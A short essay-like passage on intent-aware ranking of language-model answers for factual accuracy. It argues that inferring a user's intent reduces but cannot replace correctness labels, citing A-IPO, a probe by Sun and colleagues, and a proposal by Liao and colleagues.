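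Making the ranking depend on intent therefore still requires correctness labels. A-IPO relies on a fact-checker and Wikipedia, and Sun and colleagues' probe is trained on questions whose correct answers are known. Inferring the intent can reduce the number of claims that need labels, since a story about Atlantis contains few such claims. In a mixed answer such as a travel plan, the remaining claims can be labelled individually.

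Making the ranking depend on the user's intent can't supply a correctness label that nobody has. If a tenant asks whether the landlord read a letter, knowing that the tenant is deciding whether to send another might favour an answer that explains how to get proof of delivery, but it wouldn't establish whether the landlord read the letter. Liao and colleagues proposed adapting to intent because some queries can't be verified, but the proposal seems better suited to open-ended queries, where the missing information is the user's purpose.
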